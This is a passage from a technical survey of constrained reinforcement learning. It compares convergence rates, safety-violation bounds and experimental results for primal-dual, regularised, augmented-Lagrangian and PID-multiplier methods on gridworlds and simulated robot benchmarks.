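The tracking argument makes this precise. Let Φ_t measure how far the current policy lags behind the best policy for the current price, in both action values and log-probabilities. With m constraints and one policy step per round,

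$$\Phi_{t+1}\le\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\Big(\Phi_t+\frac{2m}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\|\lambda_{t+1}-\lambda_t\|_\infty\Big).$$

The second term is the distance the target moves, and the factor in front reflects the policy step's progress. At γ = 0.99 that factor is 0.995, so the lag settles at no more than about 200 times the target's movement per round. The lag shrinks in proportion to η_λ.

The rate follows from this lag. A lag of order η_λ causes an error of order η_λ/τ in the measured slope of the dual function, which in turn causes an error of order η_λ/(τμ) in the multiplier. Because the policy's sensitivity to the multiplier is of order 1/τ, the final error is of order η_λ/(τ²μ). With τ and μ both of order ε, η_λ has to be of order ε⁴. Up to logarithmic factors, the multiplier needs about 1/(η_λμ) rounds to converge, which is of order ε⁻⁵.

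A sharper version exploits the fact that close to its target the policy step roughly squares the error instead of multiplying it by a constant. If E_t is the largest difference in log-probability between the policy and its target, then

$$E_{t+1}\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big(E_t+\frac{2\sqrt m}{\tau(1-\gamma)}\|\lambda_{t+1}-\lambda_t\|\Big)^2 .$$

The lag is now of order (η_λ/τ)², so η_λ can be as large as ε^2.5 and the rate improves to ε^−3.5. With two policy steps per round the rate is ε^−2.75, and with more steps it approaches ε^−2, the rate for the full inner loop.

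Squaring helps only if the error is already small. At γ = 0.99, E_t must be below about 0.01, so every action probability must be within about 1% of its target before the first multiplier update. Lu and colleagues meet this condition by solving the first inner problem accurately, which adds on the order of log(1/ε) steps.

In the toy problem, episodes last one step, so a single policy step is exact and the policy has no lag. With τ, μ and η_λ all equal to 0.01, the multiplier takes about 150 rounds to climb from 0 to near 1. Its error then shrinks tenfold about every ten rounds, and p settles at 0.310. Near the same solution, regularised updates with equal speeds need about 9,900 rounds for the same reduction. Longer episodes would narrow this gap, because the multiplier would have to take many small steps for the policy to keep up.

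### Which policy is the last iterate

After its final multiplier update, the October algorithm by Lu and colleagues restarts from the initial policy and runs the policy optimiser for about log(1/ε) more steps with the last multiplier held fixed. It returns the result of this recovery run, not the policy it was training before, and the theorem applies to that result. In the variant without a penalty on the multiplier, the recovery run uses the average of all multipliers instead of the last one. "Last iterate" here means a single policy that a developer can store and deploy, as opposed to a mixture.

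Ding and colleagues describe the policies of Ying and colleagues and of Gladin and colleagues as coming from a subroutine, and stress that their own guarantees show that the whole sequence of policies is stable. For RPG-PD, every sufficiently late training policy is nearly optimal. For OPG-PD, this is true of the base policies π̂_t, but the gradients come from the predictions π_t. The augmented Lagrangian method returns the solution of its last inner problem, and its theorem does not cover policies taken from the middle of an inner loop.

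For the single-step method, the distinction is small. The tracking bounds imply that, late in training, the running policy's cost differs from its target's by only order ε³, so the recovery run would change little. But this relies on the tiny multiplier steps that the theorem prescribes. With larger steps, which most developers would use, the running policy could lag well behind the multiplier. The developer should then test the recovered policy, since that is the one to be deployed.

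### Rates and assumptions

The table gives the order of the number of policy updates needed to reach an error of ε in both reward and constraint violation. Most of the entries come from a compilation by Lu and colleagues. The third column sets ε = 0.1 and ignores constants, as well as logarithms unless the rate itself is logarithmic. "Coverage" means that episodes can begin in every state or that every policy reaches every state.

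| Method | Updates | At ε = 0.1 | Constraints | Policy covered | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPG-PD (Ding and colleagues) | ε⁻⁶ | 1 million | one | late training policies | minimum action probabilities |
| Regularised primal-dual (Müller and colleagues) | ε⁻¹⁰ | 10 billion | several | late training policies | fixed episode length |
| Regularised with fixed cap (Tran and colleagues) | ε⁻⁴ | 10,000 | several | final training policy | linear CMDP, fixed episode length |
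| C-PG, tables (Montenegro and colleagues) | ε⁻² | 100 | several | final training policy | coverage; constants may be unbounded |
| C-PG, general policies | ε⁻⁶ | 1 million | several | final training policy | coverage, Fisher non-degeneracy |
| PDR-ANPG (Mondal and Aggarwal) | ε⁻⁴ | 10,000 | one | final training policy | Fisher non-degeneracy |
| ReLOAD (Moskovitz and colleagues) | no rate | – | several | final occupancy measure | known transition probabilities |
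| OPG-PD (Ding and colleagues) | log²(1/ε) | 5 | one | late base policies | coverage, unique optimal visits; constants may be unbounded |
| Augmented Lagrangian (Lu and colleagues) | ε⁻⁶ | 1 million | several | last inner solution | coverage |
| Accelerated dual descent (Ying and colleagues) | ε⁻² | 100 | several | recovery run | coverage, inner loop |
| Bisection (Ying and colleagues) | log²(1/ε) | 5 | one | recovery run | coverage, inner loop |
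| Cutting planes (Gladin and colleagues) | log(1/ε) | 2 | a few | recovery run | uniform ergodicity, inner loop; very small ε |
| Regularised dual descent (Lu and colleagues) | ε⁻² | 100 | several | recovery run | inner loop |
| One policy step per round | ε⁻⁵ | 100,000 | several | recovery run | none beyond Slater |
| The same with a warm start | ε⁻³·⁵ | 3,200 | several | recovery run | accurate first policy |

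The sources disagree on one entry. Lu and colleagues list coverage as a requirement of tabular RPG-PD, but Ding and colleagues say the method needs no exploratory starting distribution and state the result under the Slater condition alone.

The drop from ten billion updates to 3,200 is an advance in what researchers can prove without coverage, although Müller and colleagues' figure is for episodes of fixed length and the newer one is for discounted problems. The smallest numbers in the table are the least informative. OPG-PD's "5" comes from the same bound that requires over 110,000 rounds in the toy problem. The cutting-plane count is inversely proportional to a numerical constant that Gladin and colleagues put at about 10⁻⁷ in theory but usually about 0.1 in practice, so the guarantee may overstate the work needed by a factor of a million.

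Most of these rates also assume exact action values. If an agent estimates them from samples, the single-step method has an error that further training does not remove. Lu and colleagues' bound for the policy optimiser multiplies the estimation error by 2/(1−γ)², which is 20,000 at γ = 0.99. For log-linear policies, their ε⁻³·⁵ rate holds only if the features can represent the action values to within an error of order ε⁴. This error is 10⁻⁴ at ε = 0.1, far looser than the 10⁻¹⁶ that the augmented Lagrangian method requires.

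## Guarantees for every policy used during learning

A last-iterate theorem covers the policy a developer deploys, but not the harm the agent does while learning. That harm has no real consequences in a simulator, but a robot learning on a factory floor runs every training policy in the real world for at least one episode. The online theorem of Tran and colleagues bounds the violation of only the final policy, and it requires on the order of a million episodes for an error of 0.1, ignoring constants.

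### Counting unsafe episodes

If strong violation over K episodes is at most CK^α, then at most CK^α/ε episodes can exceed the budget by ε or more. How quickly this limit shrinks as a share of all episodes depends on α, which is ½ for a √K bound and 0.93 for the online algorithm of Müller and colleagues. With C = 1, ε = 0.1 and a million episodes, α = ½ gives a limit of 10,000 episodes, or 1%. With α = 0.93, the limit is about 3.8 million, which is more than the total number of episodes, and it stays above the total until K reaches around 10¹⁴.

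To limit the number of episodes that exceed the budget by any amount, Müller and colleagues suggest tightening the budget during training by about K^((α−1)/2). For α = 0.93 and K = one million episodes, that margin is 0.62, twice the budget in the toy problem, and the bound would still allow 62% of episodes to be unsafe.

Like the budget, these counts concern only a policy's expected cost. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) uses a stricter measure, which adds up the excess cost at each step so that safe steps cannot offset unsafe ones.

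### What the agent must know beforehand

No algorithm can guarantee zero violation in a completely unknown environment because, as Müller and colleagues note, the agent cannot know that an action is unsafe before trying it. Suppose the agent in the toy problem does not know which of its two actions is risky. If its first policy chooses the first action with probability q, the expected cost is either q or 1 − q, depending on which action is risky. One of these is at least 0.5, so for any q, the expected cost of the first episode exceeds the budget by at least 0.2 in one version of the problem.

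*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) shows that an agent can avoid violations altogether, with high probability, if it starts with a strictly safe policy and knows that policy's cost. If it knows only that such a policy exists and what its cost is, it can still keep its total violation bounded.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a known safe policy to achieve zero violation in every episode of a linear CMDP with one constraint. The agent considers only policies that meet the constraint under a pessimistic estimate, and picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. Early in training, there may be no such policies, so the agent runs the safe policy whenever its uncertainty about that policy's safety exceeds half the slack ξ. Otherwise, the safe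 policy itself meets the constraint under the pessimistic estimate, so the agent has at least one policy to choose from.

This fallback is rarely needed. In the one-step version of the problem, the number of fallback episodes grows like (log K)²/ξ², where K is the total number of episodes and ξ is the slack. For two actions, ξ = 0.3, K = 1,000,000 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 18,000 fallback episodes, leaving out a constant factor. The total reward shortfall is of order √K.

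### An augmented Lagrangian with a known safe policy

Efroni and colleagues had obtained strong violation of order √K with linear programs, but not with a multiplier. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) reached the same order with an augmented Lagrangian. Its algorithm, OptAug-CMDP, requires a strictly safe policy and a lower bound on that policy's slack. Müller and colleagues argue that this requirement is often realistic. For a race car that must stay on the track, for example, driving very slowly would be a strictly safe policy.

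The agent first runs the safe policy to gather data, which causes no violations but may earn little reward. With five states, five actions, five steps and a slack of 1, this phase lasts on the order of 300,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. It ensures that the safe policy also has some slack in the estimated model, which keeps the optimal multipliers bounded. In each later episode, the agent finds a policy that nearly optimises the augmented Lagrangian and then updates the multipliers.

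The optimisation in each episode requires solving many ordinary planning problems. Their number is proportional to the penalty strength divided by the permitted error. In the theorem, the penalty grows like k^2.5 and the permitted error shrinks like k^-2.5, so episode k needs on the order of k⁵ planning problems. By the hundredth episode after the initial phase, that is about 10¹⁰, before multiplying by the size of the CMDP. The 2023 paper calls the procedure efficient, but the 2024 paper by Müller and colleagues acknowledges that it lacks the efficiency they wanted.

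### Strong bounds from regularised updates

The 2024 algorithm needs no safe policy and evaluates each policy only once per episode. It combines the regularised updates with optimistic estimates of the reward, the constraints and the entropy bonus. These estimates can make untested actions look safer than they are, so the agent tries them and sometimes exceeds the budget.

The exponent 0.93 is 13/14, rounded, and results from the growing cap on the multiplier. The theorem sets the regularisation strength τ to K^(−1/7) and lets the cap Λ grow like K^(1/14). The terms τΛ and 1/Λ in the error bound are then both of order K^(−1/14), and over K episodes they add up to order K^(13/14). Müller and colleagues write that the algorithm requires no prior knowledge of the CMDP, but their theorem uses the Slater gap to set both the step size and the cap. A lower bound on the gap would be enough, with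 a worse constant.

*A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) presents UOpt-RPGPD, which shrinks the step size and the regularisation during training so that the developer need not fix the number of episodes in advance. With high probability, and for every ε > 0 at once, the algorithm violates the constraint by more than ε in at most order ε⁻⁷ episodes, even if training continues forever. A sublinear bound on strong violation allows the number of such episodes to grow without limit as training continues.

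The count also implies a bound on strong violation. If at most M ε⁻⁷ episodes exceed the budget by more than ε, then the j-th largest violation is at most (M/j)^(1/7), and summing over K episodes bounds the strong violation at order K^(6/7). Ignoring constants, for a million episodes this bound allows 1.4 million to exceed the budget by more than 0.1, which is more than the number run. The constant M is also very large because it contains the 25th power of the episode length, which is about 3 × 10¹⁷ for five steps.

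Müller and colleagues say they proved that their 2024 algorithm converges in the last iterate, but Kitamura and colleagues list it as lacking such a guarantee. Whether it converges depends on the definition of convergence. When the run length K is planned in advance, the final error shrinks as K increases, but a single run with fixed regularisation approaches a solution displaced from the optimum, however long it continues.

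### FlexDOME's shrinking safety margin

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, add a safety margin to regularised updates. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, trains against a budget that is stricter by κ_t in episode t, and κ_t shrinks as the agent learns. Earlier methods used the sum of the margins to offset the sum of the errors, which works only for weak violation. For strong violation, the margin has to cover the error in each episode separately:

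$$\text{violation}_t\le\Big[H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_t}+\frac{4H}{\Xi}\tau_t-\kappa_t\Big]_+ .$$

As before, Φ_t measures the distance from the regularised solution, H is the episode length and Ξ is the Slater gap. Zuo and colleagues set the step size to t^(−5/6) and the regularisation to t^(−1/6) and split the error into four parts.

| Source of error | Shrinks like | At episode 1 million, constants aside |
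|---|---|---|
| Distance of the starting point from the solution | t^(−1/2) | 0.001 |
| Finite step size | t^(−1/3) | 0.01 |
| Estimates from limited data | t^(−1/6) | 0.1 |
| Displacement by regularisation | t^(−1/6) | 0.1 |

The margin has one part for each of the four sources of error, and each part shrinks like t^(−1/6). The errors from the starting point and the step size shrink faster than this, so the margin eventually exceeds them. The estimation error and the displacement shrink at the same rate as the margin, up to logarithmic factors, so their parts of the margin must have a large enough constant from the start. Once the margin covers all four errors, every later policy stays within budget and the strong violation stops growing. With high probability, the total strong violation is therefore constant up to logarithmic factors.

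This safety lowers the reward by up to Hκ_t/Ξ in each episode, and the sum of t^(−1/6) over K episodes is of order K^(5/6). FlexDOME's strong regret, which sums only the positive reward shortfalls, is of the same order. Zuo and colleagues say that changing the rates at which the parameters shrink cannot reduce this regret to √K.

#### What FlexDOME must know

FlexDOME must be given the Slater gap Ξ, but not a safe policy. The multiplier ranges from 0 to 4H/Ξ, and the margin's constant also contains 1/Ξ, although the main theorem describes that constant as depending only on the number of constraints, states, actions and steps. If the developer overestimates the gap, the guarantee no longer applies.

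The constant also determines when the guarantee becomes informative. In the toy problem, the budget is 0.3, but the formula gives an initial margin of 94 even without its logarithmic factor. No policy can meet a budget tightened that much. The proof therefore assumes the worst possible violation in every episode until the margin falls to half the Slater gap, which takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ episodes. Halving an already small gap multiplies this number by roughly 500. In their simulations, Zuo and colleagues scale the margin down by a factor of 100,000, which the theorem does not cover.

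A second theorem uses fixed parameters. It guarantees zero violation and a reward within order ε of the optimum after order ε⁻⁴ rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. This number of rounds appears to assume exact values. With the same parameters, the paper's bound for estimated values leaves an error of order √ε after ε⁻⁴ episodes, which is too large for a margin of order ε to offset. Under the shrinking schedule, the reward gap is of order t^(−1/6), so reducing it to ε takes order ε⁻⁶ episodes.

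### Order-√K violation without a last-iterate guarantee

In *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) achieve strong regret and strong violation of order √K without regularisation. Their algorithm, CPD-PO, sets the multiplier to (H+1)/Ξ if the current policy appears to exceed the budget and to zero otherwise, instead of updating it gradually.

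With exact values, this makes the policy's Lagrangian equal to its reward minus a large penalty for any violation. An unsafe policy then cannot score higher than the best safe one:

$$L(\pi_t,\lambda_t)\;\le\;J_R(\pi^*)\;\le\;L(\pi^*,\lambda_t).$$

The policy's regret is the sum of the differences between the right and left sides. No difference is negative, so a good episode cannot cancel a bad one. The multiplier is larger by 1/Ξ than the proof requires to deter violations, so each unit of violation adds at least 1/Ξ to the regret. Low regret therefore implies low strong violation. With estimated values, the same argument holds up to errors that sum to order √K.

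In the toy problem, the multiplier switches between 0 and 6.7 and never settles at its optimal value of 1. The combined objective rises up to p = 0.3 and falls steeply beyond it. It therefore favors policies near the optimum, but the theorem does not guarantee where the policy will be in the last episode.

A developer can still get a single policy from such a run by picking one of the stored policies at random. With C = 1 and a million episodes, the chance that this policy exceeds the budget by 0.1 or more is at most 1%. The actual constant makes the guarantee much weaker. With five states, five actions and five steps, Stradi and colleagues' bound on this chance does not fall below 100% at ε = 0.1 until about 5 billion episodes, even ignoring logarithms and numerical factors.

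### Which guarantee suits which use

The table compares the methods, with all constants in the third column set to 1.

| Method | Strong violation | Episodes over budget by 0.1 or more, in 1 million | Final policy | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs (Efroni and colleagues) | K^(1/2) | 10,000 | not covered | no safe policy or gap |
| OptAug-CMDP (2023) | K^(1/2) | 10,000 | not covered | safe policy and its slack |
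| CPD-PO (2024) | K^(1/2) | 10,000 | not covered | Slater gap |
| Regularised primal-dual (2024) | K^0.93 | no limit | covered for planned length K | Slater gap |
| UOpt-RPGPD (2024) | K^(6/7) | no limit | converges to the optimum | Slater gap |
| FlexDOME (2026) | near-constant | 10, but no limit with its actual constant | safe and near-optimal late in training | Slater gap |
| Known safe policy, linear CMDP (2025) | zero | 0 | safe, reward not covered | safe policy and its slack |

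A developer who trains in a simulator and deploys one fixed policy needs a last-iterate guarantee and can ignore violations during training. A system that keeps learning in the field may never have a final policy, so its strong violation matters more. Zuo and colleagues give the example of power-grid control, where repeated violations accumulate as mechanical or thermal stress on the equipment.

A cumulative bound suits their other example, automated anaesthesia, less well because a few severe errors can cause irreversible harm. A strong violation of 0.7 could come from 70 episodes that each exceed the budget by 0.01, or from one episode that exceeds it by 0.7. An anaesthesia system needs a limit on each episode, so the developer has to supply a safe policy before learning begins.

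## Experiments with last-iterate methods in simulated tasks

Simulations can measure how far an ordinary run oscillates and how quickly the remedies reduce the oscillation, which can be inferred only roughly, if at all, from the worst-case constants in these theorems. Researchers have run them on problems with at most a few dozen states, where the optimal policy is easy to compute, and on simulated robots controlled by neural networks.

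### Small problems with a built-in conflict

Müller and colleagues compared their regularised algorithm with the plain primal-dual method of Efroni and colleagues on a random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. Both algorithms had to learn the transition probabilities while acting. The constraint signal was 1 − r plus a little noise, where r is the reward, so its correlation with the reward was about −0.94. A constraint drawn independently of the reward would have been easy to satisfy, because two random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, and neither algorithm would have oscillated. They tried six hyperparameter configurations per algorithm and reported the best, with regret curves averaged over five runs.

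The plain method kept violating the constraint for as long as it ran. The regularised method's swings died down, and its policy approached the safe optimum. The plain method did better on weak regret and weak violation, but the regularised method did better on the strong versions. The plain method's total strong regret must keep growing in proportion to the number of episodes, because its swings persist. Its strong regret curves can look as if they are flattening, and only the episode-by-episode plots show the continuing swings.

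A larger learning rate made the plain method oscillate faster, but only the strength of the regularisation changed the size of the oscillations. A conserved quantity in the unregularised toy problem may explain this. When the steps are small, the starting point fixes the value of that quantity, which determines the size of the loop the run follows. Scaling both step sizes together changes only how quickly the run goes around the loop. A developer who lowers the learning rate to calm an oscillating run will therefore get slower oscillations, which can look like convergence in a short run.

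The two-action test in the October 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues is simpler still, since it has no noise and nothing to explore. NPG-PD never settled in 1,000 rounds with a policy step of about 1.39 and a multiplier step of about 0.063, whereas dual descent with one policy step per round did. The policy it settled on is about 0.01 over budget because Lu and colleagues penalised the squared multiplier with a strength of 0.01, although they describe the violation as converging to zero.

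Moskovitz and colleagues built a two-state problem in which the reward is also the constrained quantity. One action earns 1 and the other earns 0, and the agent may choose the first at most half of the time. With a policy table, the plain method oscillated while its average converged, and ReLOAD converged without averaging. They then replaced the table with a neural network. ReLOAD still reached the saddle point, apart from some noise in its value estimates, while the plain method oscillated around it. The average of the plain method's network weights did not converge either.

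Two more experiments gave similar results. Tran and colleagues ran their algorithm with and without regularisation on a synthetic linear CMDP, and the unregularised version had larger oscillations. Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on tabular CMDPs, some with fixed limits and some with limits that the agent had to estimate from noisy samples. The violation in each episode stayed near zero, and the strong violation almost stopped growing. The FlexDOME runs used a far smaller margin than the one in the theorem, so they support using a decaying margin but not the theorem's constants.

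### Gridworlds

Both 2026 papers by Lu and colleagues compare several last-iterate methods on the same two gridworlds. In Constrained Cliff World, which has 21 states and four actions, the agent must reach a goal while rarely falling off a cliff. In Constrained Deep Sea Treasure, which has 25 states and two actions, the agent descends one row per step towards a treasure and must mostly avoid two landmines. Each episode starts in a state chosen uniformly at random, so the tests satisfy the coverage assumption by design.

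In the May paper, Lu and colleagues ran each method for about 1,000 policy updates. For each method, they reported the settings with the smallest reward gap among those whose final policy violated the constraint by at most 0.001. On Cliff World, the augmented Lagrangian, RPG-PD and the dual descent of Ying and colleagues all approached the optimum without noticeable oscillation. ReLOAD also reached it, after oscillating rapidly at first. The regularised method of Müller and colleagues did not reach the optimal policy. This is odd because its update differs from RPG-PD's mainly in leaving out the minimum action probabilities, so the failure may be due more to the settings than to the method.

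The augmented Lagrangian needed a search over only three step sizes, with the penalty strength fixed at 10, whereas the search for RPG-PD covered 75 combinations of settings. This difference counts in favour of the augmented Lagrangian, which is fairly easy to set up if the fixed penalty was not tuned beforehand.

The October paper adds dual descent with one policy step per round, which Lu and colleagues found converged faster than the five earlier methods, without oscillating. It used slightly more updates than those methods (1,050), including 50 to solve the first inner problem accurately. With both regularisation strengths at 0.0001, as in these experiments, the theorem for a warm start requires a multiplier step on the order of 10⁻¹⁰, ignoring constants. The smallest step Lu and colleagues tried was 0.0001, a million times larger. In these gridworlds, the policy can therefore track a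 multiplier that moves much faster than the proof allows.

Lu and colleagues also tried log-linear policies on Cliff World, with 60 features instead of the 84 entries of a full table. The augmented Lagrangian converged reliably, while ReLOAD and the log-linear version of RPG-PD performed poorly. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a learned multiplier to the standard algorithm PPO, did about as well as the augmented Lagrangian, even though no last-iterate theorem covers it.

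### ReLOAD on simulated bodies

For larger tests, Moskovitz and colleagues searched the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated jointed bodies, for constraints that make standard agents oscillate. They call the resulting set the Oscillating Control Suite. It has five tasks:

- a two-legged walker with a constraint on its height
- the same walker with a constraint on its velocity
- a reaching arm with a constraint on its velocity
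- a four-legged walker with a constraint on the torque at its joints
- a humanoid with a constraint on its height.

They added ReLOAD to two existing deep reinforcement learning agents, IMPALA and DMPO, and trained every combination with eight random seeds.

The final behaviours show the effect of convergence. With an ordinary multiplier, the height-limited walker usually ended up lying down or walking normally, while with ReLOAD it shuffled forward on its knees. The arm, which had to hold its tip inside a target area, either stopped moving inside the target or ignored it and swung in circles at full speed under the ordinary method. Under ReLOAD it moved quickly and kept its tip in the target. Both compromises differ from a mixture of the two extremes, since a walker that lies down in half of its episodes and walks upright in the other half may have the right average height without ever learning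 to kneel.

Catch, a ball-catching game, has the same structure on a smaller scale. The agent incurs a cost of 0.2 for each step in the three leftmost columns, and the limit of 1.0 allows about one trip to the left per episode. The ReLOAD agent waited on the right until the last moment and then made the catch within the limit, instead of alternating between lingering on the left and ignoring balls there.

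#### The comparison with other remedies

ReLOAD had the highest average score at the end of training in every comparison on the Oscillating Control Suite. The other methods included the ordinary multiplier, a PID-controlled multiplier (which also reacts to the size and trend of the violation) and a multiplier fixed at its estimated optimum.

The fixed multiplier's lower score is consistent with the scalarisation fallacy, but an error in the multiplier could also explain it. Moskovitz and colleagues only estimated the optimal multiplier, by averaging the final multipliers of the oscillating runs.

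The details of the implementation also matter. Applying the optimistic correction directly to the gradients of the network weights worked almost as well as ReLOAD in the two-state problem, but fell much further behind in the control tasks. Successive batches of experience differ more in those tasks, a problem that ReLOAD solves by keeping a copy of the previous value network. ReLOAD also limits how far the policy can move in one update, and without that limit it failed to converge even in the two-state problem.

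The score itself needs some care. It is the task reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit:

$$\text{weighted reward}=J_R(\pi)-\lambda^*\,\big[J_C(\pi)-d\big]_+ .$$

In the toy problem, where λ* is 1, the weighted reward equals p up to the budget and 0.3 for every p above it. A policy that always takes the risky action therefore scores the same as the optimum. Swings in the policy lower the average score only through their cautious phases. For example, a run that alternates between p = 0 and p = 0.6 averages 0.15. The paper uses a normalised estimate of λ*, so the scores may not be exactly equal in its tasks. But a high weighted reward still does not show that the final policy stayed within its limit. The training curves and the observed behaviour are better evidence of that.

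### How averaging over seeds hides the swings

Researchers usually train an agent several times with different random seeds and plot the mean. When Moskovitz and colleagues did this for the walker at several height limits, learning with the ordinary method looked stable, and the swings were visible only when they plotted a single run.

The mean looks stable because the runs oscillate out of phase. At any moment some are over budget and others under it, so their errors cancel, just as errors cancel over time in the weak violation. The average of eight equal waves with random phases typically has about 35% of the height of a single wave. In the toy problem, where each run moves between 0 and 0.65, the mean of eight runs would usually stay within about 0.1 of the 0.3 budget, even though about half of the runs would be over budget at any given moment.

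Error bars don't reliably expose the problem either. The standard error measures how precisely the mean has been estimated, so it shrinks as the number of runs grows, even though no individual run becomes safer. Without extra runs, researchers can plot individual runs, or they can compute each run's violation, set negative values to zero and only then average, as Müller and colleagues do with strong regret.

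### Limits that keep the swings out of sight

The Real-World RL Suite is a common test for applied agents, but oscillations rarely appear in it because Calian and colleagues chose extreme constraint limits to avoid them. Moskovitz and colleagues still tested ReLOAD on the suite's walker, cartpole and quadruped tasks, at three of these limits per task and four levels of difficulty.

ReLOAD matched or beat the earlier methods on nearly all of these tasks and had a clear lead at the hardest settings. There were few swings to damp, so damping probably doesn't explain that lead. The underlying agent might, because ReLOAD used DMPO while the main baselines used an older algorithm, D4PG. Moskovitz and colleagues treat the suite as a sanity check, and they built a second one, the Oscillating Control Suite, because the first suite could not test what they were interested in.

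The same question arises for one of the gridworlds, the October version of Deep Sea Treasure, where Lu and colleagues require a safety return of at least 9.99 out of a possible 10. Near such a limit, swings are small in absolute terms even if they are large relative to the budget, as in the toy run with a budget of 0.02.

### Safety-Gymnasium: comparable, not better

The May 2026 paper includes the most direct test of whether a last-iterate method improves on current practice. Lu and colleagues used three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard benchmark, in which a simulated ant, half-cheetah or hopper must run forward but may accumulate a cost of at most 25 per episode for moving too fast. They built two versions of their augmented Lagrangian method (ALM), one on PPO and one on SPMA, a newer policy-gradient algorithm. They compared these with PPO-Lagrangian and with constrained policy optimisation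 (CPO), which enforces the limit within each policy update and does not carry a multiplier from one update to the next. They left out ReLOAD because it had no public deep-learning implementation.

Each method was trained on ten million samples with five seeds, and each final policy was tested for ten episodes. Each table cell gives the mean return, the mean cost relative to the limit, and, in brackets, the worst run's cost relative to the limit. A negative cost means the policy stayed within the limit.

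| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Final policies over the limit, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,224; −5.0 (−2.3) | 3,010; −7.7 (−3.2) | 1,675; −6.6 (+7.7) | 1 |
| SPMA-ALM | 3,202; −2.7 (+7.2) | 2,933; −0.7 (+1.9) | 1,687; −6.1 (−2.7) | at least 4 |
| PPO-ALM | 3,043; +2.4 (+12.7) | 2,934; −7.1 (−3.8) | 1,644; −9.9 (−2.9) | at least 2 |
| CPO | 3,011; −11.3 (−4.0) | 2,686; +6.2 (+68.6) | 1,683; +3.9 (+50.1) | at least 3 |

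The last column is reconstructed from the published percentiles, which fit exactly five values per method and task, one for each training run, so one can work out the second-worst run as well as the worst. Some of the excesses are tiny. For example, one SPMA-ALM run on the ant task was over the limit by only 0.3, which is too small to distinguish from zero with ten test episodes.

Lu and colleagues describe their methods as performing comparably to the baselines, and the returns confirm this. They also conclude that SPMA-ALM satisfies the constraint most consistently, with lower mean and tail violations. Their figures do not support this against PPO-Lagrangian, which had a lower mean cost in all three tasks and a better worst run in two. SPMA-ALM did stay closest to the limit and oscillate least during training, so it left little of its budget unused, but it had the highest return only on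 the hopper.

Several implementations in OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, rescale the training objective using the multiplier. Lu and colleagues removed this heuristic from the baselines because it has no theoretical basis. Its removal makes it more striking that PPO-Lagrangian still ended within the limit in 14 of 15 runs.

The oscillation problem is more serious on some tasks than on others. On these three tasks, a well-tuned multiplier was good enough, and a method whose simpler versions are proven to converge brought no clear gain. The limit may be part of the reason. Each step above a speed threshold adds one unit of cost, and episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so a limit of 25 permits speeding in about 2.5% of steps, which is close to one end of the possible range. The limits in the Oscillating Control Suite lie in the middle of the range, where the ordinary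 method fails visibly. Nobody has yet run the augmented Lagrangian there, or ReLOAD on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, so we cannot tell from these two sets of results which remedy is better.

The CPO results also show that a mean can obscure a single severe failure. On the half-cheetah, CPO's mean excess was 6.2, but one run exceeded the limit by 68.6, reaching nearly four times the permitted cost, and the next worst exceeded it by only 1.2. On the hopper, one run exceeded the limit by 50.1 and the other four were safe.

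### Chosen conflicts, tuned settings and exact costs

Most of these experiments use tasks designed or selected so that reward and safety conflict. Reward and constraint are exact opposites in the two-action problem and nearly so in the random CMDP, and the Oscillating Control Suite contains only settings in which standard agents had already failed. Such tasks are a sensible way to test a remedy, but they can't be used to estimate how often oscillations occur in tasks not selected for them. Each control task also has only one constraint. Multipliers can interact when there are several constraints, and Moskovitz and colleagues leave experiments with more constraints to future work.

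Tuning makes the final policies look safer than those a developer would get at the first attempt. For Safety-Gymnasium, Lu and colleagues list search ranges with 72 combinations for PPO-Lagrangian and 216 for PPO-ALM. From each search, they kept the setting with the highest return among those that roughly met the limit. They list only one combination for CPO, so its two disastrous runs may partly reflect a lack of tuning.

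Such a search can select settings whose runs happened to stop in a safe phase. Suppose every run oscillates and has an even chance of stopping in a safe phase. Then all five runs of a setting end safely with probability 1/32, so about two of 72 settings would look reliable by chance. PPO-Lagrangian's high returns suggest that luck was not the main cause, because a run that stops in a cautious phase usually earns little. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds would settle the question. The gridworld comparisons are more vulnerable to luck because they rank settings by the final policy and have no random seeds to average over.

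A real deployment also lacks the exact cost signal that a simulator provides. A simulator computes the walker's height, the torque at each joint and whether the agent has stepped on a landmine, so the only error in the measured violation comes from sampling a limited number of episodes. With a noisier signal, the optimistic update would do worse in the short run, because twice the current value minus the previous one has five times the variance of a single measurement if measurement errors are independent. Most of that extra noise cancels in the multiplier over successive rounds, but a consistent error does not. If the cost signal misses a fifth of the harmful steps, a method whose measured cost converges exactly to a limit of 25 will have a true cost of about 31.

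## Experiments on the multiplier's instability and its control

The multiplier's update rule is usually a single line of code, and several groups have tried to stop the oscillations by changing that line without changing the policy's algorithm.

### From integral control to PID

A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target and adjusts an input to close the gap, as cruise control adjusts a car's throttle. In safe reinforcement learning, the quantity is the policy's cost, the target is the budget and the input is the multiplier. Stooke and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the usual update is an integral controller, because the multiplier is a constant K_I times the running total of past violations. This causes the multiplier to lag and overshoot. When they trained a simulated four-legged robot to press buttons, the cost and the multiplier oscillated a quarter of a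 cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

Their PID controller adds a proportional and a derivative term. With g_k for the violation in round k,

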